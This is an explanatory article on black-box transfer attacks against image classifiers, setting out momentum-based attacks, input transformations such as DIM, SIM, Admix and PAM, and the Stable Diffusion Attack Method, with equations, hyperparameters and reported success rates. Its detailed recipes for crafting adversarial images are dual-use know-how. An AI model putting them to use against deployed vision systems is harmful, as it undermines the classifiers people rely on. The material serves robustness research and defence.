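# Mixing diffusion-generated images into transfer attacks on image classifiers: methods, gains and computing cost

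## What is a transfer attack, and why are its inputs altered?

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, often with high confidence, although it looks much the same to a person. A transfer attack produces such images without access to the classifier under attack. The attacker computes the change on their own model, the surrogate model, and then gives the finished image to the victim model, whose internals they cannot see. Transferability is how often adversarial examples made on a surrogate also fool victim models.

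Early transfer attacks often failed to fool classifiers other than the one used to create them. A large family of methods called input transformation attacks has improved on them by computing the change to the image on copies that have been resized, shifted, faded or blended with something else. Since 2023, some of these attacks have blended in pictures made by Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator.

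In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used linear models to explain why small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. Take a model that multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value is shifted by a small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the output rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. This rise grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for an image even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its effects on the output mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be affected in the same way.

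The same change may work on a different network because the two networks have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured these boundaries in different models and found them close together in every direction they tried. They also estimated that the adversarial examples around an image fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. Transfer is not guaranteed, though, and the same paper constructs cases in which it fails.

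### What the attacker has, and what counts as success

The literature classifies attacks by the attacker's access to the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the victim, but may query it and learn from the scores or labels it returns. A transfer attack sends no queries. The attacker needs an image, its true label, and a surrogate model trained for the same task as the victim. The attacks compared here are mostly untargeted, so they succeed if the victim predicts any wrong label.

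A perturbation budget ε limits how far each pixel value may move, usually to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. This budget is large because attacks on unseen models need larger changes than attacks on a known model. In their best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the GoogLeNet classifier, a known model, with a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark covering more than a hundred transfer attacks, write it as

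$$\mathrm{ASR}(A)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big),$$

where *A* is the set of adversarial examples, *f* the model under test, and $y_i$ the true label. The sum makes no allowance for images that the model already misclassified before anyone touched them. Each of those counts as a success, so the choice of test images matters.

Most of the comparisons relevant to generated images use a set of 1,000 pictures from a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), an entry to a follow-up contest, the organisers wanted pictures that competitors could not have tuned their systems on. They gathered images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with classifiers trained on ImageNet (the standard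 collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), and checked the labels by hand. They gave participants 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 for scoring. Because classifiers proposed the labels, ordinary ImageNet models should classify most of these pictures correctly before any attack.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate adversarial images, rejects the set because several pictures carry watermarks or other edits, because such sets force all images to one size, and because the victim model should classify the clean images easily, since otherwise attacks get credit for errors they did not cause. Two attacks can still be compared on the same images despite these objections. Sample size is the more practical limit, because with 1,000 images, chance alone can move a success rate near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction.

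### From one gradient step to momentum

Training a classifier means computing the gradient of a loss *J*, which measures how wrong the classifier is, and adjusting the weights to lower *J*. In attacks of this kind, the attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of *J* with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise *J*.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this once:

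$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The attack moves every pixel value by the whole budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This takes a single gradient evaluation, which is one forward and backward pass through the surrogate.

A single large step assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line over the full distance. The iterated version, I-FGSM, takes *T* smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

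$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t}J(x_t,y)\big),\qquad x_0=x.$$

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of past gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 contest, and nearly every attack discussed below builds on it:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\cdot g_t+\frac{\nabla_{x_t}J(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_{x_t}J(x_t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

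Here $g_t$ is the accumulated gradient, which starts at zero, and μ is the decay factor, which sets how much of $g_t$ is kept for the next step. Gradient sizes vary considerably between iterations, so dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts them all on the same scale.

The usual settings are ε = 16, α = 1.6, *T* = 10 and μ = 1.0. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16, so no pixel value can change by more than ε, and it changes by the full 16 only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. With μ = 1.0, the attack follows the sign of the unweighted sum of all normalised gradients so far. Dong, Liao and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 and found that transfer was highest near 1.

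### Why the iterated attack overfits

Iterating an attack makes it stronger on the surrogate but can make it transfer less well to other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception-v3, a convolutional image classifier, and tested them on the related Inception-v4. FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of the images and Inception-v4 on 28.2%. I-FGSM raised the rate on Inception-v3 to 100% but lowered the rate on Inception-v4 to 22.8%. When they increased the number of iterations from one to ten, transfer gradually fell.

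Their explanation is that the decision boundaries of two models are similar but not identical. Around any image, the surrogate has regions of high loss that other models lack. An attack that always follows the latest gradient tends to end in one of these regions. The altered image then exploits a peculiarity of one network, much as an overtrained model memorises its training data. Momentum helps because a direction that recurs over many steps is less likely to be a local oddity. With momentum, success on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%, and the rate on the surrogate stayed at 100%.

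Dong, Liao and colleagues also mention that part of the gain may come from using more of the allowed change to the image. Successive steps of MI-FGSM point in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM, so fewer pixels go back and forth and the total change is larger.

The comparison with training became the field's working theory. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) matches the pixels of the adversarial example to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the victims to the test data. Transferability then corresponds to generalisation, so anything that helps a model generalise might also help an attack transfer. Momentum, for example, improves the optimiser. Adding surrogates corresponds to adding training data, and attacking several at once does work well, but each surrogate has to be trained.

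Altered copies are the cheap substitute. Lin and colleagues call an alteration *T* loss-preserving if the classifier's loss on *T*(*x*) is about the same as on *x*. Given such an alteration, the combination *f*(*T*(*x*)) is in effect a new classifier that nobody had to train. An attack can then average over many of them:

$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_{x_t}J\big(T_k(x_t),y\big),$$

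and feed $\bar g_{t+1}$ into the MI-FGSM update in place of the single gradient. The derivative is always with respect to the attacked image $x_t$, and the copies serve only to compute it. Whatever in the gradient depends on the exact pixel arrangement differs from copy to copy and tends to cancel. What all the copies have in common adds up, and that part stands a better chance of holding for another network.

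Averaging gradients over altered inputs can help even when the alterations are simple. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) uses only random noise. At each step, the method corrects the gradient using the average gradient at 20 noisy neighbours of the previous step's image. For attacks built on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, this raised the success rate from 43.6% to 71.7%. More elaborate alterations should be compared against this gain.

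### Victims trained to resist

Momentum helped far less against classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, giving clean and FGSM images equal weight, its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

A model trained only on adversarial examples made from itself can remain vulnerable to those made on other models. Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) to address this. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes how to harden a classifier *F* this way: train several other classifiers with different settings, run FGSM on each of them for every training image, and train *F* on the resulting adversarial examples along with the clean images.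 Examples made on the other classifiers are likely to fool *F* too, so they stand in for the attacks *F* will face.

Almost every comparison includes three public models trained this way: Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, which are versions of Inception-v3 hardened with ensembles of three and four models, and IncRes-v2ens, an Inception-ResNet-v2. Dong, Liao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM examples from an ordinary Inception-v3 fooled them on 15.1%, 15.2% and 7.8% of images, respectively. These models are a natural test of transfer, but they were trained on one-step FGSM images, so success against them does not imply success against every adversarially trained model.

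### Five standard ways to alter the input

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Diverse Inputs Method (DIM). At each iteration, with probability *p* = 0.5, DIM enlarges the image from 299 pixels a side to a random size below 330, then pads it with zeros at random to 330 by 330. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The attack then computes a single gradient, $\nabla_{x_t}J(T(x_t;p),y)$, so it relies on momentum to combine gradients from different transformations across iterations. Random resizing and padding had earlier been used as a defence, and Xie and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial image that survives them must be harder to defend against. At a perturbation budget of 15, adding DIM to MI-FGSM raised the transfer success rate from 36.6% to 63.9% for attacks built on Inception-v3 and tested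 on Inception-v4. They also tried rotation and flipping, which worked less well.

The Translation-Invariant Method, TIM, shifts the image instead. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, had noticed that defended models rely on different parts of a picture than ordinary models do. An attack tied to the regions that matter to an ordinary surrogate will therefore miss. Their remedy is to maximise a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies,

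$$\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,J\big(T_{ij}(x),y\big),$$

where $T_{ij}$ moves the image by *i* and *j* pixels. With shifts of up to *k* pixels each way this calls for (2*k*+1)² gradients per step. But a convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted image almost as it does to the original, so the gradients are nearly shifted versions of one another. The sum then reduces to a single gradient, blurred with a kernel *W* made of the weights: $W*\nabla_x J(x,y)$. The usual kernel is a 7 by 7 Gaussian, which replaces 49 gradient evaluations with one. TIM's strength lies where its designers aimed it. In one comparison from Inception-v3 it trailed DIM on Inception-v4, 48.8% to 64.3%, and led it on Inc-v3ens3, 24.8% to 19.9%.

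Lin and colleagues chose brightness. Their Scale-Invariant Method, SIM, averages the gradient over scale copies, versions of the image with all pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on:

$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_{x_t}J\Big(\frac{1}{2^i}\,x_t,\;y\Big),\qquad m=5.$$

To check whether scaling preserves the loss, they multiplied 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and found that the average loss stayed steady for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The fifth copy has a factor of 1/16, or 0.0625, which is below that range.

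Admix, by Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, was the first of the five to bring in a second picture. Its model was mixup, a training technique that averages two images along with their labels. Used directly in an attack, mixup did badly: success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%, and transfer to Inception-v4 hardly moved, from 43.6% to 44.2%. Wang, He and colleagues suspected two faults. The second image took up too much of the mixture, and its label pulled the gradient toward the wrong class. Admix therefore adds only a little of an image *x′* from another class and keeps the original label:

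$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{1}{m_1m_2}\sum_{x'\in X'}\sum_{i=0}^{m_1-1}\nabla_{x_t}J\Big(\frac{1}{2^i}\big(x_t+\lambda x'\big),\;y\Big).$$

The share λ is 0.2. Each iteration draws $m_2$ = 3 new images and makes $m_1$ = 5 scale copies of each sum, which takes 15 gradient evaluations. With λ = 0, Admix reduces to SIM. In the Admix paper's tests, attacks made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 82.6% of the time with Admix and 69.4% with SIM.

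The Path-Augmented Method, PAM, starts from a geometric reading of SIM. For pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey, so the scale copies lie on a straight line from the image to a flat grey picture. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method*, made two complaints about this line: there is only one, and it runs too far, to a point where hardly anything of the image is left. PAM heads for several flat colours $b_j$ and shortens each path by a factor $r_j$ between 0 and 1:

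$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_{x_t}J\Big(\frac{1}{2^i}\,x_t+\Big(1-\frac{1}{2^i}\Big)r_j\,b_j,\;y\Big).$$

Three values in each of three colour channels give 27 candidate colours. Zhang and colleagues ranked these by how well attacks along each colour's path transferred on a separate set of 1,000 images, and kept the best eight. A small five-layer network, trained beforehand, computes the factors $r_j$ for each picture. Eight paths with four copies each require 32 gradient evaluations per iteration. Most of the evidence on generated images comes from *Improving Adversarial Transferability by Stable Diffusion* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). It gives a simpler formula for PAM, with one colour and no $r_j$, but lists the same eight paths and four copies in its settings.

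Zhang and colleagues tested PAM's components separately. In attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2, SIM scored 67.7%. Shortening its path gave 68.3%, adding the extra flat colours alone gave 79.7%, and doing both gave 81.2%. Blending in flat colours, which contain no picture, therefore added twelve points on its own. The comparison somewhat favours PAM, because they gave SIM 32 scale copies to equalise the computation, and from the eighth copy on every pixel is within one brightness level of plain grey. Those copies take as much computation as the others but can contribute very little.

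Results also vary between studies. Admix, transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, scored 82.6% in its own paper, 80.1% in tests by Zhang and colleagues and 77.1% in tests by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used the contest images, while the other two studies used images from the ImageNet validation set. A difference of a few points between attacks from different papers therefore means little. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues runs every attack under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The rates below are percentages, and all five input transformations run on top of MI-FGSM.

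| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 41.4 |
| TIM | 97.8 | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 41.7 |
| SIM | 100.0 | 70.2 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| Admix | 100.0 | 79.9 | 67.7 | 32.5 | 41.8 |
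| PAM | 100.0 | 81.3 | 73.3 | 27.1 | 43.0 |

The second row shows that I-FGSM overfits. Among the methods that alter inputs, using more copies does not reliably give better results. DIM computes only one gradient per iteration, yet it beats SIM on every ordinary victim in the table. PAM leads on the two convolutional victims, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, but falls behind Admix on ViT, a vision transformer whose architecture differs more from the surrogate's. Newer transformations such as BSR and OPS score well above all of these.

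The last column hardly moves. An adversarially trained model that fails on about 40% of the images whatever the attack is most likely failing on many of them unattacked, and the success rate credits the attacker with those errors. (This model is a different one from the three ensemble-trained victims above.)

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Admix takes its added content from photographs of other kinds of things, and PAM uses flat colours. An image generator, here a diffusion model, can instead supply a new picture of the same kind of thing as the input.

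A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, one takes a clean picture $z_0$, picks a noise level *t*, and blends the picture with random Gaussian noise ξ:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\xi.$$

The fixed numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ shrink from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* grows, so the blend goes from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise ξ from $z_t$ and *t* by minimising the squared error. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats until the result looks like something from the training data. If the network also receives a text description, both in training and when generating pictures, the description guides what the picture shows.

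Running a large network many times over a full-size image takes a lot of computation, so a latent diffusion model works on a compressed version. One network compresses the image into a much smaller array of numbers called the latent. The model adds and removes noise only in the latent, and a second network then turns the final latent back into pixels. Together, these two networks are called an autoencoder. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model trained on a very large collection of captioned images.

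Diffusion models can start from an existing picture instead of pure noise. Image-to-image generation compresses the picture into a latent, adds noise, and denoises the result into a new picture, guided by a text prompt. The strength, a setting between 0 and 1, controls how much noise is added. A strength near 0 leaves the original almost unchanged, while near 1 very little of it survives and the prompt determines most of what appears. Values in between tend to keep the broad layout and colours but change the details. Lower strength also takes less computation because denoising starts later in the schedule. At 0.7, the model runs roughly the last 70% of the steps. Because the added noise is random, one photograph and one prompt can produce any number of different pictures.

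## How are Stable Diffusion images mixed into an attack?

The Stable Diffusion Attack Method (SDAM) generates new pictures at every iteration, blends each of them with the attacked image, and computes the gradient on the blends. Liu and colleagues introduced it in November 2023. Earlier work had found that classifiers generalise better when trained on both real photographs and Stable Diffusion pictures than on either alone, and Liu and colleagues reasoned that combining them might also help an attack transfer. The rest of the method comes from earlier attacks, with the scale copies taken from SIM, the idea of blending in a second picture from Admix, and the update from MI-FGSM.

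### One iteration, step by step

The attack starts from the clean image $x_0$ and repeats five steps, ten times over:

1. Stable Diffusion takes the current image $x_t$ and the prompt "a photo of *y*", where *y* is the true label, and makes *n* new pictures by image-to-image generation. Each starts from different random noise.
2. The attack blends each picture with $x_t$, pixel by pixel. The attacked image gets the share η and the generated picture gets the rest.
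3. It makes *m* scale copies of each blend.
4. It runs every copy through the surrogate, measures the loss against *y*, and averages the gradients with respect to $x_t$.
5. It feeds the average into the MI-FGSM update.

The second, third and fourth steps make up the central equation of the method:

$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_{x_t}J\Big(\frac{1}{2^i}\big(\eta\,x_t+(1-\eta)\,x_t^{j}\big),\;y\Big).$$

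Here $x_t^{j}$ is the *j*-th generated picture at iteration *t*, *i* indexes the scale copies, *J* is the surrogate's loss, and $\bar g_{t+1}$ is the averaged gradient. The mixing ratio η ranges from 0 to 1. At η = 1, the generated pictures contribute nothing, so SDAM reduces to SIM.

Liu and colleagues set η = 0.6, *n* = 20, *m* = 5 and the strength to 0.7, after trying other values with SDAM-Fast, a variant that generates its pictures only once. The other settings are the usual ones for MI-FGSM. With these settings, the surrogate receives 20 × 5 = 100 different inputs per iteration, and the attack uses 200 generated pictures over ten iterations.

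The paper doesn't report two settings that affect the pictures, the number of denoising steps and the guidance scale. A higher guidance scale makes a picture follow the prompt more closely but lowers its quality, so a different value could noticeably change the pictures used in the attack. Hugging Face's *Image-to-image*, the documentation for a widely used diffusion model library, lists defaults of 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. With 50 steps, a strength of 0.7 means about 35 rounds of denoising per picture.

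The contest pictures are 299 pixels a side, but the image-to-image script released with Stable Diffusion rounds each side down to a multiple of 32, which gives 288. Anyone using that script would have to enlarge the result before blending it pixel by pixel.

The prompt also requires the label in words, which can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. The attacked image gives Stable Diffusion some indication of which crane is meant, since part of the image's layout and colour survives at a strength of 0.7. Liu and colleagues do not say how they worded such labels.

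### Following one pixel

Suppose a pixel of the attacked image has the value 100, and the same pixel in one generated picture has the value 150. The blend is

$$0.6\times100+0.4\times150=60+60=120.$$

The attack then makes five scaled copies, each with half the input values of the one before. If the surrogate's inputs start at 0 for black, each halving darkens the image, so a pixel with the value 120 in the first copy has the values 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 in the others. If the inputs run from −1 to 1, each halving moves every pixel halfway toward mid-grey, which is 127.5 on the 0–255 scale.

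Now let the attack raise the pixel from 100 to 116, the most that the perturbation budget allows. If the generated value stays at 150, the blend becomes 0.6 × 116 + 0.4 × 150 = 129.6. The surrogate receives a change of 9.6 instead of 16, and each further copy halves it again:

| Scale factor | Blended pixel, if zero is black | Blended pixel, if zero is mid-grey | What remains of a change of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
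| 1 | 120 | 120 | 9.6 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 123.8 | 4.8 |
| 1/4 | 30 | 125.6 | 2.4 |
| 1/8 | 15 | 126.6 | 1.2 |
| 1/16 | 7.5 | 127.0 | 0.6 |

The last column is the same under both conventions, because the position of zero shifts the pixel values but not the differences between them.

The victim model receives the finished image without any blending, so it gets the full change of 16. While the attack is being computed, each of the surrogate's 100 inputs contains a weakened version of the perturbation with another picture laid over it. A direction that raises the loss across these inputs has to work at reduced size and against 20 different overlays, which is harder than raising the loss on the attacked image itself.

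The figure of 9.6 assumes that the generated pixel stays at 150. In SDAM it usually changes, because the next iteration generates new pictures from the altered image and fresh noise. If the new value were 140, the blend would be 125.6. The change of 5.6 from the original blend would then combine the attack's own effect with a chance difference between the two generated pictures.

### How the mixing ratio enters the gradient

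Write $u_{ij}$ for the input that the surrogate actually receives:

$$u_{ij}=\frac{1}{2^i}\big(\eta\,x_t+(1-\eta)\,x_t^{j}\big).$$

A backward pass through the surrogate gives $\nabla_u J(u_{ij},y)$, the gradient with respect to this input. The attack needs the gradient with respect to $x_t$. If the generated picture counts as a constant, raising a pixel of $x_t$ by one unit raises the same pixel of $u_{ij}$ by η/2<sup>*i*</sup> units and changes nothing else. By the chain rule,

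$$\nabla_{x_t}J(u_{ij},y)=\frac{\eta}{2^i}\,\nabla_u J(u_{ij},y),$$

and the average over all inputs becomes

$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{\eta}{m\,n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{2^i}\,\nabla_u J(u_{ij},y).$$

The factor η now multiplies the whole sum. MI-FGSM divides the averaged gradient by the sum of its absolute values, which contains the same factor, so η cancels. For example, if a two-pixel image has a gradient of (3, −1), the absolute values add up to 4, and dividing gives (0.75, −0.25). With η = 0.6, the gradient shrinks to (1.8, −0.6), the absolute values add up to 2.4, and dividing gives the same result. Even without this normalisation, η would not affect the update, because it is the same in every iteration and the attack uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient.

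A smaller mixing ratio η therefore does not make the attack take smaller steps. η affects the attack through $u_{ij}$, where it determines the images on which the surrogate's gradient is computed. At η = 0.9 these images are close to the attacked image, and at 0.3 they are mostly the generated one. The factor itself matters only at η = 0, because the attacked image is then absent from every blend and the gradient is zero.

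The scale factors, by contrast, vary from copy to copy, so they stay inside the sum and do not cancel. The brightest copy has a weight of 1, just over half of the total, and the faintest has a weight of 1/16.

Each copy's contribution depends on both its weight and the size of the surrogate's gradient, which may be larger at the fainter copies. If scaling left the loss exactly unchanged, so that $J(sx,y)=J(x,y)$ for every image *x* and every factor *s* in use, differentiating both sides would give $s\,\nabla J(sx,y)=\nabla J(x,y)$. The gradient at the half-scale copy would then be twice as large, and the factor of 1/2 would cancel the increase. All five copies would contribute the same gradient, making four of them redundant. Scale copies can add information only because real classifiers are not exactly invariant to scaling.

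### Do gradients pass through Stable Diffusion?

The derivation above treats each generated picture as a constant, but SDAM makes the pictures from the attacked image. Changing a pixel of $x_t$ would therefore alter the blend by a second route, through Stable Diffusion. Including that route gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}J(u_{ij},y)=\frac{1}{2^i}\Big[\eta\,\nabla_uJ(u_{ij},y)+(1-\eta)\Big(\frac{\partial x_t^{j}}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_uJ(u_{ij},y)\Big].$$

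The matrix $\partial x_t^{j}/\partial x_t$ measures how much each pixel of the generated picture changes with each pixel of the attacked image when the random noise is held fixed. If raising the attacked pixel in the example by 1 also raised the generated pixel by 0.2, the blend would rise by 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 instead of 0.6. The mixing ratio would no longer cancel, because it would set the relative weights of the attacked image's direct effect on the blend and its effect through the generator.

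Liu and colleagues do not say whether their gradient includes the second route. Their equation takes the derivative with respect to $x_t$, which is consistent with including or omitting it. The paper contains no pseudocode, and its only link to code for the generator is to Stable Diffusion, not an implementation of the attack.

The attack probably treats the pictures as constants. Stable Diffusion's own image-to-image script turns off gradient tracking and saves its results as ordinary image files, so using it unchanged would leave no gradient to pass back. Liu and colleagues also attribute the method's computational load to generating many pictures in each iteration. They never mention differentiating through the generator, which would require a backward pass through both halves of the autoencoder and every denoising step for each of the 20 pictures. The question doesn't arise for SDAM-Fast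 after its first iteration, because its pictures come from the clean image and do not change when the attack does.

In each iteration, Stable Diffusion first produces 20 pictures from the current image. The attack then treats these pictures as constants when it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked image. The perturbation can still influence later pictures, because the next iteration starts from the altered image, but the gradient does not include that influence. The attack therefore does not search for changes that would make Stable Diffusion produce a more misleading picture, as it would if it attacked the generator and the classifier together.

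The prompt also works against such an effect. It still names the true class no matter how far the attack has moved the surrogate's prediction, so each new batch of pictures should show roughly the right kind of object. Because Stable Diffusion samples the 20 pictures randomly from what it could produce for that image and prompt, two runs on the same photograph will give somewhat different adversarial examples unless the attacker fixes the random seed.

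### How the mixture differs from Admix and PAM

SIM, Admix and PAM all give the surrogate at least one copy with the perturbation at full size, while SDAM never does. The table gives the weight of each ingredient in copy *i*, counting from 0. In PAM's row, $r_j$ is the factor that shortens the path to the flat colour.

| Attack | What it blends in | Weight of the attacked image | Weight of the other picture | A change of 16 in the first copy |
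| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIM | nothing | 1/2<sup>*i*</sup> | none | 16 |
| Admix | photograph of another class | 1/2<sup>*i*</sup> | 0.2/2<sup>*i*</sup> | 16 |
| PAM | flat colour | 1/2<sup>*i*</sup> | (1 − 1/2<sup>*i*</sup>) $r_j$ | 16 |
| SDAM | generated picture of the same class | 0.6/2<sup>*i*</sup> | 0.4/2<sup>*i*</sup> | 9.6 |

Admix adds a faint second picture on top of the attacked image, so its weights in the first copy sum to 1.2. SDAM replaces part of the attacked image, and its weights sum to 1. To compare the two directly, one can rewrite the SDAM blend as $0.6\,(x_t+0.67\,x_t^{j})$. In Admix's terms, SDAM adds the second picture at a strength of about 0.67, more than three times Admix's 0.2, and then dims the result. (The Admix paper also uses the letter η, but for the strength of the added picture. A larger η there means more of the second picture, while in SDAM it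 means less.)

Such a large share goes against the advice of Wang and colleagues, who introduced Admix and concluded that the attacked image should dominate the blend. They tested the two suspected faults of ordinary mixup separately. Keeping the original label and mixup's proportions improved the attack, and reducing the second picture's share while still mixing the labels improved it more. Admix, which makes both changes, did best.

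Those tests used pictures from other classes. SDAM's blend is ordinary mixup with a second picture from the same class. Both pictures should show class *y*, so mixing their labels in any proportion would give *y*, which removes the conflict over labels. A large second picture may also do less harm when it shows the same kind of object.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for Admix does not easily extend to mixing in a second picture of the same class. They suggest that adding a small amount of another class moves the input closer to a decision boundary, where the gradient gives a more accurate direction for the attack. As a check, they tried Cutmix, which pastes a patch of another picture over the image and need not bring it closer to a boundary. Cutmix transferred much less well than Admix, and on adversarially trained models it did worse than SIM. A picture of the same class would not obviously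 push the blend toward a different class. The blend may still lie nearer a boundary because two overlaid pictures look unlike anything in the surrogate's training data, but Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

Unlike SDAM, PAM changes the proportions of the mix from copy to copy. Its first copy is the attacked image alone, and each later copy contains less of that image and more of the flat colour. For a pixel of 100, a white target at 255 and no shortening of the path, the values in the four copies are 100, 177.5, 216.3 and 235.6. SDAM mixes the attacked image and the generated picture 60 to 40 in every copy, and both fade together.

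Liu and colleagues describe their method in PAM's geometric terms by writing the scale copies as

$$\frac{1}{2^i}\,\bar x=\frac{1}{2^i}\,\bar x+\Big(1-\frac{1}{2^i}\Big)\cdot 0,\qquad \bar x=\eta\,x_t+(1-\eta)\,x_t^{j}.$$

The copies therefore lie on a straight line from the blend $\bar x$ to an all-zero image. Liu and colleagues call this end point only a "pure color image". It is mid-grey for inputs from −1 to 1, though it is often taken to be black.

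On this reading, PAM varies the end of the path, going from one image to eight flat colours, while SDAM varies the start, going from 20 blends to a single colour. An attack can do both, and Liu and colleagues also tested SDAM-Fast with one of PAM's additional paths. SDAM on its own keeps the long path that Zhang and colleagues criticised in SIM. In SDAM's faintest copy, the attacked image has a weight of 0.6/16, or less than 4%.

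## How much does transfer improve over standard augmentation?

SDAM beat all five standard transformations on every classifier not used as its surrogate. Its lead over PAM, usually the strongest of the five, ranged from 4.7 to 28.3 percentage points. These figures all come from Liu and colleagues, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments.

The tests use 1,000 of the contest images and seven classifiers. Four are ordinary convolutional networks: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101. Each of these is the surrogate in turn, with the other three as victims. The ensemble-trained models Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens are always victims. This gives 24 pairs of a surrogate and an unseen victim. Six of the seven classifiers belong to the Inception family, and none is a vision transformer.

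DIM, TIM, SIM, Admix and PAM all ran on top of MI-FGSM with the same perturbation budget, step size and ten iterations as SDAM, so momentum cannot explain the differences between them. The number of gradient evaluations might explain them, since SDAM uses 100 per iteration and the baselines use at most 32 (PAM).

### One surrogate at a time

These are the success rates, in percent, for adversarial examples made on Inception-v3. The last column gives the difference between SDAM and PAM in percentage points.

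| Tested on | DIM | TIM | SIM | Admix | PAM | SDAM | SDAM minus PAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 (surrogate) | 95.9 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.1 | −0.2 |
| Inception-v4 | 62.2 | 46.8 | 68.0 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 13.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 58.5 | 40.9 | 65.5 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 93.1 | 15.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 51.3 | 37.7 | 60.4 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 90.9 | 17.5 |
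| Inc-v3ens3 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 35.3 | 38.3 | 45.6 | 72.3 | 26.7 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 21.6 | 24.7 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 44.6 | 71.4 | 26.8 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 11.1 | 16.2 | 19.7 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 46.8 | 20.6 |

On ResNet-101, Admix improved on SIM by 7 points, PAM improved on Admix by 6, and SDAM improved on PAM by 17.5, more than the two earlier gains combined. The difference was larger on IncRes-v2ens, the hardest model to attack, where PAM improved on SIM by 6.5 points and SDAM improved on PAM by 20.6. SDAM-Fast scored between PAM and SDAM on every unseen model.

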